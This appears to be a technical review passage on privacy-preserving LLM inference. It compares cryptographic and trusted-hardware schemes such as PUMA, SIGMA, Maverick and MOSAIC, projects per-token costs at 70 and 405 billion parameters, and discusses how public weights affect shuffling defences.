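A company that rents machines to run its own weights should check the host column first. It can then rule out NEXUS, Euston, BumbleBee and SIGMA, although all four are designed to hide the weights from users. PUMA and the confidential GPU remain.

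PUMA would suit a company with a small model that can rent from three providers unlikely to collude. A company with a larger model will probably choose confidential GPUs and accept the risk of physical attack.

If only the company's own staff use the model, the company can encrypt both the weights and the queries under a single key that it keeps. None of the nine rows covers this option. Sharing the key with users is no problem, because they work for the company. The scheme would still be slow, since multiplying two ciphertexts takes more work than multiplying a ciphertext by a known weight.

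## Why few schemes protect the model and stay accurate and fast

A company's own staff may know the model's weights, but outside customers usually may not. The amount of work private inference takes depends on who may know the weights.

| Who may know the weights | Multiplying by the weights | Softmax, GELU and layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| User and host | Host multiplies masked numbers by known ones | User computes them unencrypted |
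| Host only | Host multiplies ciphertexts or shares by known numbers | Under cryptographic protection |
| User only | Product of two secrets | User computes them unencrypted |
| Neither | Product of two secrets | Under cryptographic protection |

NEXUS and BumbleBee belong in the second row, where the company runs the model on its own machines. The multiplications are comparatively easy because the company knows the weights, but the nonlinear functions are hard because neither side may see the activations. The hospital could use them to solve for the weights, and the company could use them to search for the record token by token.

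If the hospital may know the weights as well as the record it wrote, it can safely see the activations, because they reveal nothing more. Its computer can then apply softmax to ordinary numbers, which takes almost no time.

### When the user may know the weights

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the first row. The client masks its activations, the host multiplies them by the public weights, and the client removes the mask's effect and computes the nonlinear functions. Slalom used the same masking, but its enclave had to do a full multiplication to prepare each mask. *Maverick* builds its masks from a public list of vectors, which the host or anyone else can multiply by the weights once, in advance.

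Suppose the weights are M = [[2, 3], [4, 5]], the hospital's activations are the column (5, 4), and all arithmetic is modulo 16. The list contains the vector (2, 1) and its published product with M, (7, 13). The hospital picks a secret number, 7, and uses 7 × (2, 1) = (14, 7) as its mask. It sends (5, 4) + (14, 7) = (19, 11), which is (3, 11). The host returns M(3, 11) = (39, 67), which is (7, 3). The hospital then subtracts the mask's contribution, 7 × (7, 13) = (49, 91), which is (1, 11). This leaves (6, 8), the correct product, since M(5, 4) = (22, 40).

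*Maverick* makes a mask by adding up a small secret selection from a list of thousands of vectors, because a mask made from one vector would be easy to guess. It assumes that nobody can tell such a sum from random numbers without knowing the selection. For a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, the client's work during the query took 7.3 milliseconds, compared with 135 milliseconds for doing the multiplication itself.

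This is fast enough for large models. On Qwen2.5-72B, the client side took 19 to 27 milliseconds per generated token, excluding the time spent preparing masks beforehand. Rounding the weights and activations to whole numbers changed the perplexity of the two Qwen models by at most 0.04%.

The hospital would still face network delays and a large storage requirement. Each multiplication in a sequence needs its own round trip, so Merbaum and colleagues ran the client on a GPU connected directly to the host's. Qwen2.5-72B has 80 layers with about four successive multiplications in each. At 10 milliseconds per round trip, a client across town could wait around three seconds per token unless it combined some of the rounds. The client must also store the published products, which take up more space than the weights and would need at least 280 GB for this model.

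*Maverick* also runs a model with 400 billion parameters, but only in a mode that checks the host's arithmetic and lets the host read the prompt.

### What each shortcut is worth

Luo and colleagues compared CENTAUR, which takes both shortcuts, with systems that keep the weights secret-shared. Multiplying by known, shuffled weights made CENTAUR's linear layers 1.8 to 2.8 times as fast. Computing the nonlinear functions on shuffled activations made softmax up to 105 times as fast, GELU up to 77 times and layer normalisation up to 50 times.

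In MPC, hiding the weights in the linear layers takes only a few times more work. Far more of the slowdown comes from the nonlinear layers, which are slow whenever the weights are hidden from the user, even if the company owns its machines. This may be why PUMA, which also hides the weights from each server, was no slower than BumbleBee on BERT-Base.

In their study of the shuffling defence, Li and colleagues explain the difference by counting operations. A linear layer needs one secure multiplication and one truncation. A nonlinear layer needs many of both, plus comparisons, which add up to tens of rounds. They cite earlier studies in which nonlinear layers took 75% to 90% of the total, but they call that total latency in one place and communication in another. The two shares are the same only when the network accounts for nearly all the time.

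The range also doesn't fit the speedups they cite. If nonlinear layers take 75% to 90% of the running time, removing that time makes a system at most 4 to 10 times faster, but schemes that reveal activations are reported to be tens of times faster. Either nonlinear layers took more than 90% of the time in those comparisons, or the linear layers also got faster, as they did in CENTAUR.

The share also changes as models grow. It was at most a third when BumbleBee ran LLaMA-7B, and Das and colleagues note that the traffic for multiplying by the weights increases with model size. Both kinds of layer may therefore be slow for a company that hides the weights of a large model.

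### What each way out gives up

Designers have tried to avoid this work in several ways, and the hospital or the company loses something each time.

Replacing softmax and GELU with simpler functions lowers accuracy, as MPCFormer's results on GPT-2 showed. Close polynomial approximations avoid most of this loss but still require much of the computation. Al Badawi and colleagues put the slowdown of CKKS-encrypted inference, compared with unencrypted inference, at roughly four orders of magnitude. At that ratio, an answer that normally takes five seconds would take about 14 hours.

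Showing activations to the user or host gives up security. According to Li and colleagues, designers first tried to make this safe by limiting the number of queries and then by using Bayesian networks, but later work found both insufficient. Shuffling is a more recent attempt, and Li and colleagues have now attacked that too. A company should therefore be wary of any new method of hiding activations until others have tried to break it.

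When a scheme adds a helper, such as SIGMA's dealer or PUMA's third server, the privacy of the record and the weights depends on parties keeping a promise that neither the hospital nor the company can check.

Trusted hardware moves that trust to a manufacturer and to whoever guards the building. A company can put the whole model on a confidential GPU or use a smaller amount of trusted hardware. MOSAIC, which Merbaum and colleagues compare with their own system, connects a trusted GPU to three untrusted ones that do the matrix multiplications. Unlike Slalom and *Maverick*, it hides both the input and the weights from the untrusted GPUs, including for a 72-billion-parameter model. The trusted side takes 43 milliseconds per token.

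MOSAIC comes closest to meeting every goal, but it adds random noise to the results, so its answers are not exact. It also does not check whether the untrusted GPUs multiplied correctly. Whoever breaks into the trusted GPU presumably gets the record. MOSAIC's security also depends on newer masking methods, which are easy to get wrong. Merbaum and colleagues show that a version of *Slalom at the Carnival*, an earlier attempt to make Slalom's masks easier to prepare, can leak information about the client's input.

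### The plateau at 13 billion parameters

Many schemes now give the model some protection. In Das and colleagues' audit, 49 of 62 systems claim to hide both the input and the weights, at least from the client. But few of them do so for a model of useful size at a useful speed.

Das and colleagues tracked the largest model that anyone had run under full cryptographic protection by the end of each year.

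| Year | Largest model | System | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.34 billion parameters | Iron | Two parties, end-to-end time |
| 2023 | 7 billion | PUMA | Three servers, end-to-end time |
| 2024 | 13 billion | SIGMA | User, owner and dealer, online time only |
| 2025 to July 2026 | No increase | – | – |

Over the same period, the largest public models passed a trillion parameters, nearly 80 times SIGMA's record of 13 billion. That record relies on a dealer and leaves out the time to make and send the keys. Without a dealer, and with everything counted, the limit would be closer to BumbleBee's 7 billion, making the gap wider.

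Two systems in the audit run larger models, but neither is directly comparable with the record. CryptoMoE runs a mixture-of-experts model with 16.4 billion parameters, but only about 2.8 billion are active for each token. FLUTE reaches 70 billion parameters by encrypting only part of the model.

The audit ends in July 2026. *Maverick*, published in September, uses cryptographic masks to keep the input private on a 72-billion-parameter model. It is well past the plateau in parameter count, as is MOSAIC if one accepts its trusted GPU. But both let a trusted party compute the nonlinear functions unencrypted, so they do not show that anyone can now run a model that size without letting the customer or any hardware see the activations.

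Little seems to have changed on that harder problem. *From Models to Services* (2026), a November review of security assurance for hosted models, finds that most cryptographic evaluations still use models no larger than BERT and that latency remains orders of magnitude higher than in ordinary inference. It also notes that the provider has to run the protocol. A hospital can't add MPC to a commercial chatbot on its own, whatever its budget.

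Some of the plateau may come from habit. Researchers test BERT-Base because earlier papers did, and they need results they can compare. But the resources needed to test larger models would put off most laboratories anyway.

### What a token would cost at 70 billion parameters

Das and colleagues estimated these costs from 256 published measurements of 20 systems. They fitted a power law to each system separately:

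cost ∝ P^β

P is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large takes ten times as long if β is 1 and about three times as long if β is 0.5. SIGMA's designers tested models from 0.124 to 13 billion parameters, so Das and colleagues could fit β to the results. When a paper included only one large model, they assumed that computing time grows in proportion to P and that traffic for activations grows with the square root of P.

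| System | Measured, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, online phase only | 23–38 s | 115 s | 6.4 min |
| NEXUS, average over a batch of 32 | 52 s | 7.6 min | 44 min |
| PUMA | 164 s | 27 min | 2.6 h |
| BumbleBee | 832 s | 2.3 h | 13 h |
| NEXUS, one query | 28 min (upper limit) | 4 h | 23 h |

These times are for a single token, so at SIGMA's 115 seconds, a 500-token answer would take 16 hours. An unprotected 70-billion-parameter model produces a token in tens of milliseconds, so the private versions are three to five orders of magnitude slower.

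To check the projections, Das and colleagues refitted SIGMA's curve without the 13-billion-parameter model and predicted that model's results to within 7.7% on time, 2.5% on traffic and 5.3% on key size. That test only required extrapolating from 7 billion parameters to 13 billion, less than a twofold increase. The projections extend to 70 billion and 405 billion, more than five times and about 31 times the size of the largest model SIGMA's designers measured. For the systems with one data point, Das and colleagues varied β between 0.8 and 1.2, which changes PUMA's projected time at 70 billion parameters from 27 minutes to anywhere between about 17 and 43.

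The SIGMA projection is probably somewhat low. The projected increase from 38 to 115 seconds implies a β of about 0.66, but SIGMA's time grew with a β of about 0.8 between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Small models lower the fitted value, perhaps because fixed overheads take up a larger share of their time. At a β of 0.8, the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 2.4 minutes per token, and the 405-billion-parameter model would take about ten minutes instead of 6.4.

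The time per token that an extrapolation starts from can matter more than β. Starting from the eight minutes that BumbleBee reports, instead of 832 seconds, would give about 80 minutes per token at 70 billion parameters instead of 2.3 hours. For PUMA, Das and colleagues start from the 164 seconds that a second token takes, because the time for the first also includes processing the prompt. *From Models to Services* quotes about five minutes per token, and starting from that figure would give 50 minutes instead of 27.

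The traffic estimate for BumbleBee looks low too. It assumes that traffic grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so ten times as many parameters produce 3.2 times as much traffic. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 is twice as wide as the 7-billion one and has two and a half times as many layers, so it has about five times as many activations. That would raise the projection from 18 GB per token to about 28 GB.

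None of these corrections changes a projection by as much as a factor of ten, but better systems could. For HE, scaling Cerium's 134 seconds for Llama 3 8B in proportion to model size gives about 20 minutes at 70 billion parameters, compared with the table's upper limit of four hours.

Das and colleagues identify three "structural walls" behind these times:

- SIGMA's keys would grow to about 1.4 terabytes at 70 billion parameters. Sending them would take 20 minutes at 9.4 Gbps, ten times as long as the online phase.
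- The projected traffic, 18 to 58 GB per token, would take 24 to 77 minutes at 100 Mbps, whatever the speed of the processors.
- HE gets down to minutes per token only by averaging over a batch.

They call these physical and system limits that changes to protocols alone can't overcome. That is too strong for the first two, because the data volumes come from current protocols. FuseFSS has cut SIGMA's key size for BERT-Base by a quarter, and BumbleBee cut the traffic for one kind of matrix multiplication sixfold. The limits on bandwidth are physical, but nobody has shown that private inference has to send this much data.

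### Pattern or proven limit

Two papers describe the trade-off as if it were general. Luo and colleagues write of an "impossible trinity" of privacy, efficiency and performance, where performance means the quality of the model's answers. They base this on their observations that existing MPC schemes protect the data but are slow, or lose accuracy when designers replace the slow functions, while shuffling schemes are fast and accurate but leak information.

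This is a fair description of the field, but the CENTAUR paper doesn't prove that the three goals are incompatible. It also presents CENTAUR as a scheme that achieves all three, which would be impossible if they were. The attacks on shuffled activations weaken that claim, but even if CENTAUR fails, that doesn't prove that later schemes must fail too.

The other paper is Yaluhin's survey, in which no family of schemes met more than two of three criteria. The five families are secure computation, trusted hardware, fixed disguises, differential privacy, and combinations of trusted hardware with disguises. Each family's basis for security determines which criterion it misses. The criteria differ from Luo and colleagues' because Yaluhin wanted to judge which schemes people are likely to adopt.

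This result depends on which schemes exist and how strictly they are scored. If someone published a confidential GPU service with convincing protection against side channels, trusted hardware might meet all three criteria under the same scoring.

In 1987, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that parties can compute any function together without revealing their inputs, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Gentry's 2009 scheme made the same possible with one server and encrypted data. Because a model is a function, a scheme can hide both the query and the weights and still return the original model's answer, if it is given enough time. It is unclear how fast such a scheme can be, and neither Luo and colleagues nor Yaluhin proves a lower bound on the time it must take.

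Al Badawi and colleagues note that the 20 frameworks they examined can evaluate the nonlinear functions in modern models under HE, which recent surveys had judged infeasible. They still consider this impractical for many uses in which a person waits for the answer.

*No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* (2024) proves a trade-off between privacy and utility for a different kind of protection, in which users randomise their prompt before sending it to a model that reads it. If the hospital randomises its records so thoroughly that one about asthma and one about diabetes produce the same messages, the host can't give different advice for them. Encryption escapes this limit because the host's reply is also encrypted, so it can depend on the diagnosis without the host being able to tell which diagnosis it was.

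### When the weights are public

If the hospital uses a model whose weights anyone can download, the scheme no longer has to keep the model secret. How much accuracy the hospital loses depends on how far such models trail the best closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag in days from the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, compared with 368 for the leading closed model. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

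The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public on November 4. Laboratories may also have had stronger unreleased models. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, so about three months is a low estimate.

For many hospitals, a model three or four months behind is good enough, so they can choose simpler protection. A hospital that buys its own machines needs no private inference, although Merbaum and colleagues cite an estimate of $0.55 to $1 million for the cluster needed to run Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series. If the hospital rents a confidential GPU instead, an attack on the hardware would still expose its records, but no company would lose its model weights.

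Cryptographic schemes also get easier when the model's weights are public. Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026) designed a protocol for this case in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*. According to Merbaum and colleagues, it needs less client storage than *Maverick* but relies on two servers that don't collude.

Public weights weaken some other schemes. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) points out that STIP's security fails for open models, because the host can download the original weights and compare them with its shuffled copy. If a public row of weights is (3, 8, 5) and the host's copy is (5, 3, 8), the host can work out the new order and use it to unshuffle the hospital's activations. It can then search for the record token by token, as if there had been no shuffle.

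Few companies that sell a closed model will publish it to make private inference faster. But a company that fine-tunes an open model has less to hide. If it leaves the public weights unchanged and trains small private additions, as TEESlice does, it needs to protect only those additions and can leave most of the multiplications to a host that already knows the public weights.
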